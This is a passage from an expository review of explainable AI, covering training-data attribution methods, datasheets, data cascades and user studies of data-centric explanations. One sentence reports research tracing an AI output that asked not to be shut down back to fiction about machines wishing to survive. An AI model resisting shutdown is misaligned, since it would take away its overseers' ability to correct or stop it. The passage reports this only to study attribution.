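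Koh and Liang also tested whether influence functions could help debug a model that predicts which diabetic patients will return to hospital. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, three had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the 21 who had not, so that three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the resulting model was wrong about many children in the test set. The model's coefficients did not reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. But when they computed influences for one wrongly classified child, the four children in the training set were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

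This is a rare direct comparison between explaining a model and explaining its data, and explaining the data worked better, which gives some support for looking at the data first. However, Koh and Liang had planted the fault, so they knew what to look for, and a list of coefficients is a weak baseline. LIME or SHAP, applied to the same child, might well have picked out the child feature. Influence scores would also be less helpful in the case of the pneumonia patients with asthma, because the earlier records they identify leave out intensive care too.

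### TracIn, datamodels and TRAK

Influence functions start from the trained model. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduced TracIn, which follows the training run instead. A training step on example *z* changes the parameters by −η∇*L*(*z*), where η is the step size. Because the steps are small, the loss on a test example *z*′ then falls by about η∇*L*(*z*) · ∇*L*(*z*′), which is positive if the two gradients point in broadly the same direction. TracIn adds up these products over all the steps that used *z*.

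In the earlier example of the four measurements, suppose a run starts at θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1 and a test value of 3. At first, a step on the 10 moves θ towards the test value and scores 0.1 × (−10) × (−3) = 3. Once θ has reached 4, a step on the 10 moves it away from the test value and scores 0.1 × (−6) × 1 = −0.6. The 10 is helpful early in training and harmful later, so its total score depends on when the run uses it.

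In practice, developers cannot store every step, so the usual version of TracIn uses a few checkpoints, or saved copies of the partly trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of AI models, warns that this may make the estimates less accurate. Still, TracIn did well at finding wrong labels. Garima and colleagues changed 10% of the labels in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and ranked each training image by its influence on its own loss. The first fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than half when the images were ranked using influence functions.

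TracIn and influence functions handle duplicates differently. If a dataset contains two copies of an important example, deleting one changes almost nothing, so influence functions, which approximate the effect of deletion, give both copies low scores. TracIn gives each copy credit for the training steps that used it. The better method depends on whether someone wants to know what deleting one copy would do or what the model learned from.

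Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, went back to retraining, but on an enormous scale. They trained 300,000 classifiers, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and recorded every classifier's output for a given test image. Then they fitted a linear model that predicts the output from the list of training images in each half:

predicted output = *b* + Σ *w*ᵢ, summed over the training images in the subset

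The weight *w*ᵢ is the score of training image *i*. Datamodels work much like LIME, but they leave out training examples instead of words. On new random subsets, the datamodels' predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average output of models trained on those subsets. For about half the test images, Ilyas and colleagues found fewer than 200 training images (0.4% of the total) whose removal made newly trained models misclassify the test image.

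That result matters for explanation because it shows that a prediction can depend on a small, identifiable part of the data. But very few developers could afford to train a large model 300,000 times. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, looked for a cheap approximation:

1. Replace the trained network with a linear approximation around its final parameters. The gradient of each example then serves as its list of features, which turns the problem into logistic regression.
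2. Compress these gradients, which have one entry per parameter, with a random projection that roughly preserves how similar they are to each other.
3. Apply a standard formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression.
4. Average the results over several models, each trained on a random part of the data.
5. Set very small scores to zero, since most training examples barely affect any one prediction.

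To score such methods, Park and colleagues retrained models on random subsets of the data and checked how well each method predicted the ranking of the retrained models' outputs. On this test, TRAK clearly beat influence functions and TracIn, and it could match datamodels at 100 to 1,000 times the speed. But with 100 models on CIFAR-10, its rank correlation was only about 0.36, where 1 would be perfect.

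### Attribution for one fixed run

Part of the remaining error has nothing to do with the attribution method. Because training involves random choices, the same dataset can produce different models. If *f* is the output of one such model and *f̂* is the prediction made from the data, the average error is

E[(*f̂* − *f*)²] = (*f̂* − E[*f*])² + Var(*f*)

A better method can reduce the first term. The second is the variation between training runs, which no method can predict from the dataset alone.

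Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, made this second term vanish by fixing the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice. The question then becomes how *this* run would have ended with different data. Let *f*(*w*) be the output when each training example *i* has weight *w*ᵢ. All weights are normally 1, and deleting an example sets its weight to 0. MAGIC calculates the slope of *f* with respect to every weight, through the whole of training, and predicts

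*f*(*w*) ≈ *f*(1, …, 1) + Σ (∂*f*/∂*w*ᵢ)(*w*ᵢ − 1)

The algorithm gets the slopes by working backwards from the last training step to the first, adding up each example's contribution. Storing the model at every step would take far too much memory, so the algorithm keeps only some checkpoints and reruns the steps between them as needed (*GUILD*, 2026).

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1% of CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a Google language model that they trained further to follow instructions, it was 0.97, while the older methods did no better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to TRAK, which tries to predict the average over many runs rather than the result of a single run. But it shows that attribution in a deep network can be very accurate if the question is precise enough.

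MAGIC has limits, too. For the four measurements, it would also give 2.5 instead of 2, because it follows a straight line away from the full dataset. Its accuracy likewise dropped when Ilyas and Engstrom removed 20% of the data. Explaining one output takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. That is only about 15 minutes on one GPU for CIFAR-10, but explaining thousands of outputs takes a lot of compute. MAGIC also works only if small changes in the weights have regular effects, which is not true of many standard training recipes. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, but then the data from those steps get no score.

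### Language models: matching text and text that mattered

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first major attempt to apply influence functions to large language models, with up to 52 billion parameters. The most influential passages often just shared some words with the output in smaller models, but tended to share its theme in larger ones. For an output in which an AI asked not to be shut down, for example, the influential passages included fiction about machines with feelings and a wish to survive. One odd weakness was that the influences fell almost to zero when key phrases appeared in the opposite order. All these influences are estimates, since nobody could retrain a model of that size without each passage to check them.

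Park and colleagues ran such a check on a smaller scale, and the result casts doubt on equating a source with a cause. They used mT5-small, a language model with 300 million parameters that had learned new facts from a collection of short texts. For each fact, the benchmark listed the texts that state it. BM25, an ordinary search algorithm that matches words, was best at finding these texts, scoring 0.77 out of 1, compared with 0.42 for TRAK and 0.09 for TracIn. A search engine is therefore the better tool for finding text that supports an answer.

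Then they removed texts and trained the model again, to see which ones it had needed:

| Texts removed | Fall in accuracy on the facts |
|---|---|
| Highest TRAK scores | 34% |
| Most similar according to BM25 | 10% |
| Texts that state the fact | 12% |

So the model could often still answer without any of the texts that were supposed to state the fact. Mislabelled texts in the benchmark may explain some of this, but Park and colleagues doubt that they explain all of it. The model may also have relied on texts that would not look like sources for the answer. It may have combined facts, for instance that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. It may also have learned a pattern of language, since a sentence saying that a person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian could help it to call a person from Korea Korean.

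The same thing happened with a model that matches images to captions. Removing the 400 training examples with the highest TRAK scores lowered the similarity score of a given image-caption pair by 0.36 on average, while removing the 400 examples most similar to the pair lowered it by only 0.11.

OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, is a search engine for the public training data of the institute's OLMo language models. It finds long passages that match an output word for word. This helps users check a quotation or find out whether a model has copied something, and it is fast enough to use in a chat. But the search does not use the model's parameters, so it would return the same passages if a person had typed the answer. A match shows that the text was available to the model during training, and a long, unusual match makes copying likely. Showing that the output depended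 on that text would require a method that tracks how training affected the model.

The evidence from MAGIC is stronger on this point because Ilyas and Engstrom compared its predictions with the results of actual retraining. However, both of their language model experiments involved fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. These experiments do not show which of the trillions of words in a large model's original training data led to a given answer.

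### Are influence functions too fragile?

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (Basu, Pope and Feizi, 2020) raised the first serious objection. It tested influence functions on networks of different sizes, with datasets ranging from a small collection of flower measurements to ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The estimates were fairly accurate in small networks but often wrong in very deep and wide ones, such as ResNet-50, and they were highly imprecise on ImageNet. Their accuracy also depended on the test examples and on technical choices such as weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

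This is roughly what we should expect from the derivation. It assumes that the loss is bowl-shaped, with one lowest point, but a deep network's loss has many low points, and training normally stops before reaching any of them. Koh and Liang's small network was probably too easy a test.

Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) reran experiments of this kind in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and suspected that the checking procedure caused some of the fragility. That is plausible, because deleting one example out of thousands has a tiny effect, and retraining a deep network can easily produce larger changes for unrelated reasons. If so, a poor correlation may partly reflect noise in the supposed ground truth.

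*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) made a more interesting reply. In deep networks, researchers normally replace the Hessian with a simpler matrix and add damping. Bae and colleagues showed that this calculation no longer describes retraining without an example. It describes what happens if one starts from the trained parameters θˢ and looks for new ones that minimise

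(1/*n*) Σ *D*(new output on *x*ᵢ, old output on *x*ᵢ) + ε*L*(*z*, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term, in which *D* measures the distance between outputs, penalises changes in what the model does on the rest of the data. The middle term gives the example of interest slightly more or less weight. The last term penalises changes in the parameters, and λ is the damping. The score measures how the finished model would respond if someone nudged it towards or away from one example while keeping everything else nearly the same. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), this makes the practical calculation "not an approximation, but instead the exact influence to a different object".

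So influence functions can be a sound way to answer a question about adjusting a finished model. But Koh and Liang asked what would have happened if the example had never been in the training data, and the reply does not justify using influence functions to answer that. Someone who shows a user an influential example and says the answer would have been different without it still needs a retraining experiment, or a method that has performed well when tested against one.

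### Random seeds and the realised run

*f-INE* (2025) computed influence functions, TracIn and TRAK scores for training runs that differed only in random choices, such as how the data were shuffled, and found that the scores changed considerably. A training example that looks important in one run may look unimportant in another.

One way to deal with the randomness of training is to include it in the explanation. In *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) try to predict how the data affect the whole range of outputs that repeated training would produce, rather than a single output. This can reveal examples that an average would hide, such as one that makes a model's answers much less consistent from run to run without changing the average answer. They also found that influence functions follow from this approach without assuming a bowl-shaped loss,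 which is another partial answer to the criticism that these functions are fragile.

MAGIC instead fixes the random seed and explains only the run that took place. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, point out that researchers often confuse these two aims. The difference can be large, because data that a model sees late in training tend to influence it more. An example near the end of a run may have strongly affected that model but matter much less on average across runs with reshuffled data.

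| Method | What its scores are about |
|---|---|
| Influence functions, in theory | The best possible model, with and without an example |
| Influence functions, in deep networks | A small adjustment to the finished model |
| TracIn | The steps that this run took on the example |
| Datamodels and TRAK | New models, on average, trained with and without the example |
| MAGIC | This run, repeated with different data |

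A loan applicant who asks why a bank's model rejected her is asking about the model the bank used, so a fixed-run explanation suits her better. A developer deciding whether to drop a data source before training the next model needs the average over new runs. Repeating good fixed-run attribution with several seeds can also provide this average, but an average can't be turned back into an explanation of one model.

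Even fixing the seed is not always enough. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) considers systems whose behaviour affects the data they receive next. Removing an early example from such a system's history may change how the system acts, and so what data it collects from then on. A method that holds the rest of the recorded data fixed leaves out this part of the example's effect.

### What people want from training examples

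Most of this research assumed that people want to know which single example affected a prediction most. In *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) asked people what they wanted to know. They first interviewed ten people who used or developed machine learning systems in areas such as health care, human resources and self-driving cars. None had heard of training data attribution. The developers spent much of their time finding and fixing problems in data, and some thought attribution could save them work. People who only used the systems had little interest in the training data or no time for it.

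The last finding counts against explaining data first to everyone, but it rests on very few people. Only four of the ten were users rather than developers, and the two who showed no interest in the data both used chatbots in human resources. They were also professionals working with a system, not patients or loan applicants affected by its decisions.

In the second part of the study, 31 people who had developed models used a mock debugging tool. It showed them a misclassified bird or a wrong credit score, along with relevant training examples, and they could choose how the tool defined "relevant". In 64% of cases they asked for ten examples, the maximum, and nobody asked for just one. They had no clear preference between examples that would matter if removed, relabelled or given more weight. Their choice depended on what they thought had gone wrong. Someone who suspected a wrong label wanted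 to change it, while someone who thought the model had seen too few birds of one kind wanted more pictures.

No participant therefore chose the standard definition of attribution, which is how much removing one example changes the loss. Many wanted to know what data were *missing*, which scores for existing examples can't directly show. But Nguyen and colleagues used a small sample, recruited largely through their contacts and social media, and measured what participants preferred, not whether the examples helped them repair a model.

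Some later work does use attribution to decide what data to add. *GUILD* uses MAGIC to guide the collection of new demonstrations for imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying demonstrations. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) is more cautious, because the examples that affected a model most are not necessarily the ones it should train on next. It argues that the special value of attribution is to explain *why* a choice of data worked, and that researchers should judge attribution by whether it improves such choices at the same cost.

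### The case against examples

In *The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, Dodge (2022) thinks designers should mostly avoid explaining decisions with similar training examples. One of his illustrations comes from software that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime: "The training set contained 10 individuals identical to Iliana; 6 of them reoffended (60%)".

His main complaint is that such an explanation misdescribes the system. Unless the model decides by looking up similar cases, as a method called *k*-nearest neighbours does, it did not reach its answer by comparing the case with those ten people. Their outcomes can even contradict the answer. In an earlier study by Dodge and others, the prediction for 16% of test cases did not match the outcomes of most of the identical people in the training data. Similarity is also hard to define, since two drivers with the same age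 and mileage may look alike in the data but differ in how much they drink.

The complaint about misdescription is right about similar examples, but it doesn't apply to influential ones. TRAK and MAGIC try to measure how training on an example changed the model, and the experiments with removed texts and images show how much similar and influential examples can differ. Another approach is to make the explanation true by design. Yiheng Su, Junyi Jessy Li and Matthew Lease proposed "wrapper boxes", in which a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers and a simple method such as *k*-nearest neighbours makes the final decision from those numbers. The neighbours are then the actual basis for the decision, and in the researchers' tests accuracy was mostly close to that of the original network. This doesn't explain why the network placed those cases near each other.

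Dodge's evidence about people is harder to dismiss. In a study by Binns and others, people who compared several kinds of explanation judged decisions less fair and appropriate when the explanation was a similar case. Dodge's own study found the same for fairness. Van der Waa and others found that examples persuaded people to follow a system's advice even when it was wrong, and did not improve their performance. The teaching examples from Rutgers, in DARPA's programme, did better. There is little other evidence. Of 1,102 papers on explanation by example that Keane and Kenny surveyed, fewer than five included an adequate test on users.

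A low fairness rating does not necessarily mean that an explanation is faulty. One participant in Dodge's study objected that the software had compared a defendant with only 22 identical people, and that little more than half of them had reoffended. If the training data really were that sparse, she had good reason to distrust the prediction, and she would not have learned this from a list of important features. The finding about wrong advice is more damaging, because in that case the examples gave people unwarranted confidence.

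Dodge's last objection is that, in practice, showing people training examples requires access to the data, which many developers keep secret, and permission to reveal the examples. A bank can hardly explain a refusal by showing the applicant another customer's file. Even with the name removed, the remaining details might still identify the person.

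## Telling users about the training data

A bank that cannot show an applicant other customers' files can still tell her how many past borrowers its records cover, what kinds of people they were and how it gathered the information. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) offers the best-known template for describing a dataset in this way. The template was mainly for developers, but other researchers later adapted it for people who use a finished system or receive its decisions.

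### Datasheets for datasets

Every electronic component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru and colleagues wanted every dataset to have one, because a fault in a dataset can spread to the models that learn from it. One of their examples was a test of three commercial programs that guessed people's gender. The programs were almost always right about lighter-skinned men but wrong about darker-skinned women up to 33% of the time.

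Gebru and colleagues refined the questions over about two years. They first tried them on two well-known datasets, then gave them to product teams at two large American technology companies. Around the same time, they circulated a first draft of the paper, which they posted in March 2018. The product teams answered legal and ethical questions more readily when these came up at the relevant stage of the work than when they had a section of their own. The final version has more than 40 questions in seven groups:

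| Group | Example, paraphrased |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Who paid for the dataset, and what was it for? |
| Composition | Is it a sample of something larger, and is that sample representative? |
| Collection | How did the creators get the data, and did the people in it consent? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did anyone remove records or fill in missing values? |
| Uses | Could anything about the data lead to unfair treatment of some groups? |
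| Distribution | Which licences or other restrictions apply? |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and how do users hear about updates? |

For the bank's loan records, answering the composition question would reveal that repayment histories are missing for the applicants the bank refused. For the pneumonia records, the closest question is whether anything about how people collected the data might affect future uses, and someone could answer that without mentioning intensive care.

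Gebru and colleagues mainly had in mind readers who create datasets and readers who choose them for a task. The questions help creators by making them think about what they are doing, so Gebru and colleagues did not want software to fill in the answers. They mention people affected by the resulting models only in a list of other possible readers, along with policy makers and journalists.

The comparison with electronics is weaker for these other readers. An engineer who doubts a capacitor's datasheet can measure the capacitor, and a developer can at least look through a dataset, but a loan applicant can do neither. In a 2020 version of the paper, Gebru and colleagues warned that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains, and that it is useful only if the dataset's creators are as open as possible.

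The paper has been very influential, at least among researchers, with more than 2,000 citations according to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025). The paper that introduced model cards, which summarise a model's performance, intended uses and limitations, also has more than 2,000. But the practical adoption that the 2025 paper mentions is of model cards, on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations refuse to register any training dataset without a datasheet, which suggests that many datasets still lack one.

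### Data cascades

Developers tend to neglect other work on data as well as documentation. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021) studied the consequences in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*. In 2020 they interviewed 53 people who applied AI to problems such as cancer diagnosis, crop disease, loans and poaching. Of these, 23 worked in or on India, 16 on the United States, and 14 on Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana or Uganda.

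The title quotes an interviewee who worked on health care in India. Publications about models brought prestige and jobs, while work on data was slow and hard to get credit for. University courses mostly used small, clean datasets, so many graduates had never learned to collect data or deal with messy records. Yet 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch.

Sambasivan and colleagues call the result a data cascade, which they define as "compounding events causing negative, downstream effects from data issues". Over time, these events leave a project with technical debt, or shortcuts that someone has to pay for later. For example, developers trained models to detect eye disease on spotless images, and the models then failed in clinics when there were small specks of dust on the pictures. Of the interviewees, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% had experienced two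 or more in a project. Sambasivan and colleagues found four main causes:

- **The physical world (54.7%).** Real conditions differed from the training data or changed later. A slight movement of a roadside camera could stop a system from detecting traffic violations.
- **Lack of subject knowledge (43.4%).** Developers had to decide what to discard, correct or merge in fields they did not know well.
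- **Conflicting incentives (32.1%).** The people who collected the data had other priorities, or nobody had taught them what the data were for.
- **Poor documentation (20.8%).** Teams could not work out what a dataset contained, and sometimes had to throw it away.

Datasheets most directly address the rarest of these causes. A description of the training data would not reveal that a camera had moved last week, although a note that none of the training images had spots might have warned clinics about dust.

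A team in India built a model to predict where poachers would strike, and the patrollers who were supposed to use it said the locations were wrong. The developers talked to them and learned that most poaching attacks were missing from the data. Like the doctors in the asthma case, the patrollers knew something that the records left out, but they only had a reason to raise it once they saw the model's predictions. This supports explaining the data as well as the outputs, but not explaining the data first.

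The 92% figure is the share of interviewees who remembered at least one such problem, not a failure rate for AI projects. The researchers found many of the interviewees through professional networks and personal contacts. The study gives developers good reasons to take data seriously, but whether it helps to tell *users* about the data is a separate question.

### Data-centric explanations

People who use a finished system usually hear nothing about its training data. Anik and Bunt (2021) criticised XAI for this in *Data-Centric Explanations*, writing that most explanations for users concern outcomes, such as the factors behind a decision, and "rarely communicate information on the way the system was trained". They made an exception for explanations that present similar training cases. They called the existing methods valuable and suggested that their own could complement them, so they held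 that XAI should explain the data as well as outcomes.

Some later work still fits this criticism. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (Dhar, Brandl and colleagues, 2025) contains a guide to choosing explanations for developers, professionals who use a system's outputs, auditors and people affected by decisions. Its table of methods includes feature attribution, counterfactuals and tools for examining the inside of a network, but nothing that explains training data. But the paper concentrates on systems that process text, and the 2024 survey by Xiong and colleagues had already given training data its own category.

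Anik and Bunt proposed data-centric explanations, which describe to users the data a system learned from and how people collected it. They started from datasheets and tried shorter versions until the amount of information seemed manageable. The resulting prototype had five categories, each of which opened into a list of questions and answers: collection, demographics, recommended usage, potential issues and general information. Under "collection", for example, people could read that a system for recognising facial expressions had learned from 13,233 images of 5,749 individuals, and that an operator had labelled each image from the face and the context of the photograph.

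In their first study, Anik and Bunt showed an early version to 17 people, only two of whom were experts in machine learning. All 17 liked the idea, and 16 thought such explanations could affect their trust in a system. Nine had not known that machine learning systems could be unfair. One of them assumed that a computer program would be fair because computers are accurate. Even a short description of the data could be useful to people who believe this.

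Three participants found the answers too shallow, so Anik and Bunt added detail to almost every answer. They also removed three questions, about who created, funded and maintains the dataset, which participants had understood but rated as not very useful. Removing these questions shortened the explanation but also took out facts a sceptical reader could use to judge whether the account is honest. Gebru and colleagues had asked about funding partly to reveal the interests behind a dataset.

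### Four imaginary systems

For the second study, Anik and Bunt recruited new participants, 27 of whom completed it. Nine were experts, eight had a background in computing or engineering but not in machine learning, and ten had neither. Each of them judged four imaginary systems after reading about the training data:

- A system that recommends bail decisions and one that recognises facial expressions had visibly flawed data. The samples were fairly small and unbalanced, and the descriptions mentioned known problems.
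- A system that assesses university applications and one that recognises speakers by their voices had fairly balanced data.

Anik and Bunt adapted the descriptions from real datasets and made up some of the details. Participants filled in a questionnaire about each system, then discussed all four in an interview. The median scores were:

| Measure | Scale | Balanced data | Flawed data |
|---|---|---|---|
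| Trust in the system | 6 to 42 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Fairness of the system | 4 to 28 | 22.5 | 17.5 |
| Fairness of the training | 1 to 7 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Comfort with the system | 1 to 7 | 5 | 4 |

All four differences were statistically significant. The difference in trust was 4.5 points on a scale that spans 36, and the difference in fairness was 5 points on a scale that spans 24. Even for the systems with flawed data, median trust was slightly above 24, the midpoint of the trust scale.

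Expertise made no significant difference to any of the scores. The experts' median trust score was 31.5, compared with 28 for the beginners and 26.75 for the group in between. But groups of eight to ten people can only show large differences, and a single course in machine learning was enough for someone to count as an expert.

Anik and Bunt did not include a group that judged the systems without explanations, because earlier research had found that people respond well to explanations and because they preferred to cover a wider range of systems. The questionnaire therefore cannot show that the explanations changed anyone's trust. The bail and facial expression systems always had flawed data, and the other two always had balanced data. People may be less willing to trust a computer with bail than with recognising a voice, so the scores might have differed even if nobody had read about the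 data. A group without explanations would have shown how much of the difference came from the systems themselves. Anik and Bunt could also have given each system flawed data for half of the participants and balanced data for the rest.

The interviews provide some evidence that the descriptions mattered. All 27 participants said the explanations had affected their trust, and 22 said the effect depended on what the explanations contained. One objected to a 3.7% margin of error in the data for facial recognition. A couple said the explanations had revealed problems they would otherwise have missed. Two-thirds of the participants found the demographic information most influential, and one imagined an Indian applicant using it after a university rejected him. If only 1% of the people in the data were Indian, he might reasonably suspect that the model had not learned enough about applicants like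 him.

But an explanation can also change people's trust for poor reasons. Five participants trusted the systems more simply because an explanation existed, which they took as a sign that the organisation was being open. Another participant had expected a clever algorithm to process the data, and lost confidence on learning that workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, had helped. Yet paying people to label data is common and need not make a dataset worse. To find out whether people trust the right systems, researchers would have to use systems whose accuracy and fairness they know.

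Anik and Bunt wrote in *Investigating Explanations that Target Training Data* (2021) that testing explanations of training data on real systems would require more documented datasets and more specialists willing to include such explanations. They also wanted to study how people use these explanations alongside explanations of decisions. Their own studies did not compare the two, but a later experiment, EXMOS, did.

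Participants wanted data-centric explanations for systems that make important decisions, but 22 of the 27 saw no need for them in cases such as video recommendations. The participants had just spent half an hour reading about datasets, and other people may be less interested. Nguyen and colleagues found weaker interest among the few users they interviewed about training data attribution.

### The experts' objections

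Both experts in the first study by Anik and Bunt liked the idea but worried that people without training in machine learning would not understand the information, such as how developers had prepared the data, and would have more questions afterwards. One also thought that a list of "issues" would make people complain about a dataset whether or not the system was fair.

In the second study, four of the nine experts thought the explanations would be more useful to people with a background in machine learning, but none of the 18 other participants did. All but one participant found the explanations easy to understand, and the one who didn't said this was because English was not their first language. Anik and Bunt wondered whether developers underestimate their users.

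This is a weak answer, because people can find a text easy and still draw the wrong conclusions from it. One participant doubted a system's fairness because the groups in its training data differed in size, and wanted equal numbers of men and women. But equal numbers do not make a model fair. If a bank's records include as many women as men but the bank mostly lent to women with unusually high incomes, a model trained on those records may still make poor predictions about other women.

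Participants did not reject every system that came with a list of issues, and they trusted the ones with balanced data more, so telling users about training data would not necessarily lead them to complain about every system. Some complaints would also be justified, and an organisation that receives more questions about a bail system may learn from them. But the systems in the study were imaginary, so it could not show whether people would complain about the right systems.

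In *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (2023), Anik and Bunt acknowledged that explanations of training data, like other AI explanations, can do harm. They proposed using data explanations to study such harm and ways to reduce it. In *Supporting User Critiques of AI Systems via Training Dataset Explanations* (2024), they asked 39 people to criticise an automated hiring system. One group read about the training data as a continuous story, and the other used questions and answers. The format affected what people emphasised, how accurate their criticisms were and how useful they found the explanation.

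According to *Does Explanation Presentation Format Affect How Users Assess and Understand AI?* (2024), Anik's own summary of the study, people who read the story tended to connect several problems and judge the system as a whole. People who used questions and answers made more specific criticisms and felt more in control, but they missed problems they had not thought to ask about. That is a serious drawback of the 2021 prototype's format, because the most important fact about a dataset may be one that a user has no reason to suspect.

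In their next experiment, reported in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) gave 32 people either summaries or detailed explanations of training data. The detailed explanations took more mental effort, but people preferred them. They also led people to rate the systems as fairer and more trustworthy, and to feel they understood the systems better. Hiding some of the information until people asked for it did not reliably reduce the effort, although people felt they learned more.

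This suggests that users can cope with detail, but the increase in trust is worrying. The summaries and the detailed versions had the same core content, so people seem to have trusted a system more partly because they had read more about it. Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*, warn that people may think they understand a system better than they do, and then rely on it too much. They tried to measure understanding by checking the accuracy of people's criticisms, but found this difficult because people could draw different, defensible conclusions from the same facts. Some participants also read only parts of the detailed text, possibly the parts that fitted their first impressions.

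### One description for every decision

Suppose a bank's model approves one applicant and rejects another. The description of the training data is the same for both, so it cannot explain why their results differ. The rejected applicant may learn from it that the records include few people from her district, which is a good reason to doubt the model's judgement of her. But the model might have rejected her because of an unpaid debt, in which case it would have rejected her wherever she lived.

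A data-centric explanation is also the same for every model trained on the data, so it is easy to reuse but cannot cover differences between those models, such as those between Caruana and colleagues' two pneumonia models. In the second study by Anik and Bunt, 21 of the 27 participants said the explanations helped them judge fairness at least to some extent, but six found them insufficient. Three of those six, all experts, wanted to know how the system reached its decisions and which factors it used. The study therefore does not support explaining the data instead of the model.

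Anik and Bunt now suggest adding a label to warn users that the information can help them assess a dataset's coverage and limitations, but not check whether an individual prediction is correct or fair. They also want explanations to let users act, for example by inspecting part of the data, reporting a concern or passing a case to a human.

Yurrita, Balayn and Gadiraju (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision Making*, start from the position of someone who wants to challenge a decision. They draw on research showing that people care about how an organisation reached a decision as well as about the result. They argue that explanations should help people to contest decisions, and that this requires the reasons behind the choices developers made. A data-centric explanation might tell the applicant that the bank used its own lending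 records from the past ten years. A process-centric explanation would add why the bank chose these records, why it left some people out and what harm this might cause. (In one of their 2021 papers, Anik and Bunt used "process-centric" for something else, namely explanations of how a system reaches its decisions.)

Process-centric explanations also cover choices that have little to do with data collection. A bank that wants to predict "risk" has to decide what to count as a bad loan, and one late payment is very different from a default. Another such choice is using an opaque model because it is slightly more accurate. Unlike datasheets, these explanations are for the people affected by decisions, or for their lawyers.

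An applicant who knows the reasons for choices about the training data can dispute them. If the bank left out her district because the old files were on paper and expensive to scan, she can reply that saving money does not justify a less reliable judgement of her. But she would still need to show that the gap affected her own score, which would require an explanation of the output or a method such as training data attribution. Process-centric explanations are therefore most useful for challenging the system as a whole.

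The proposal is mostly theoretical. Yurrita and colleagues did not test it on users, and they list several obstacles. Data scientists often do not notice that they are making debatable choices. Teams negotiate many decisions, so no one person may know the full reasoning, and companies have little incentive to record it. Even developers who use datasheets often do not see how filling them in relates to responsible AI. Someone would also have to decide which choices people may contest, and how to test whether the explanations help them do so.

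### Relying on the author's account

All these explanations depend on what the people who write them know and are willing to disclose. Researchers can test a feature attribution by changing the input and running the model again. A user who reads that a dataset is "representative" cannot run a comparable test, because she normally has neither the data nor a way to retrain the model. The reasons in a process-centric explanation are even harder to check, since a company can invent a respectable reason for a choice it made to save money.

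Anik and Bunt's second study illustrates the problem, although they did not design it to. Participants read partly invented descriptions of systems that did not exist, and many used the details to decide how much to trust each system. They had little alternative, but users of a real system would be in the same position if its developer exaggerated the quality of its data. The five participants who trusted the systems more just because there was an explanation would be especially easy to mislead.

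Honest accounts can have gaps too. When Gebru and colleagues wrote a datasheet for a dataset that other people had created, they had to answer some questions with "unknown". That answer is useful because readers learn where the account is incomplete, but an author can give it only if somebody has thought to ask the question.

Laws can compel developers to publish an account of their training data, and provenance records, which track where data came from and how people changed them, can make parts of that account easier to check. Expert readers may also help check it. Anik and Bunt suggested studying how journalists and organisations that buy AI systems would use data-centric explanations. A hospital choosing between two products could ask the sellers for evidence, compare their answers and have its own doctors look for missing facts about treatment, all of which would be much harder for a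 patient.

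## Whether feature attributions should describe the model or the data

Anyone who can run a model can compute feature attributions for it without trusting a developer's account of the training data. Researchers disagree about what the scores should describe. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, wrote in 2019 that an explanation is about understanding the model, not the world. Zachary Lipton wrote in 2018 that an interpretation can be informative without revealing anything about a model's inner workings, since the real goal may be to explore structure in the data.

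In their lecture slides *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig call these the narrow and the broad view of XAI. *How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) accepts both models and patterns in data as things to explain, but notes that most XAI methods aim at the model. Lipton's remark is about patterns in the records, not who collected them or why, so it supports data-centric explanations less than it may seem to.

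### Two sets of Shapley values for one score

SHAP deals with missing features by averaging the model's output over their possible values. Conditional Shapley values take this average over people who share an applicant's known features, while interventional Shapley values take it over the whole population. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP in the conditional way but approximated it in the interventional way, which is much easier to compute. The dispute over which average to use takes its name from *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020).

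Suppose a toy model scores loan applicants by income and ignores their savings. We measure both features in standard deviations from the average, and they follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) with a correlation of 0.9. Applicants with savings of 2 have an expected income of 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. One applicant has an income of 2 and savings of 2, so her score is 2.

| Features available | Interventional score | Conditional score |
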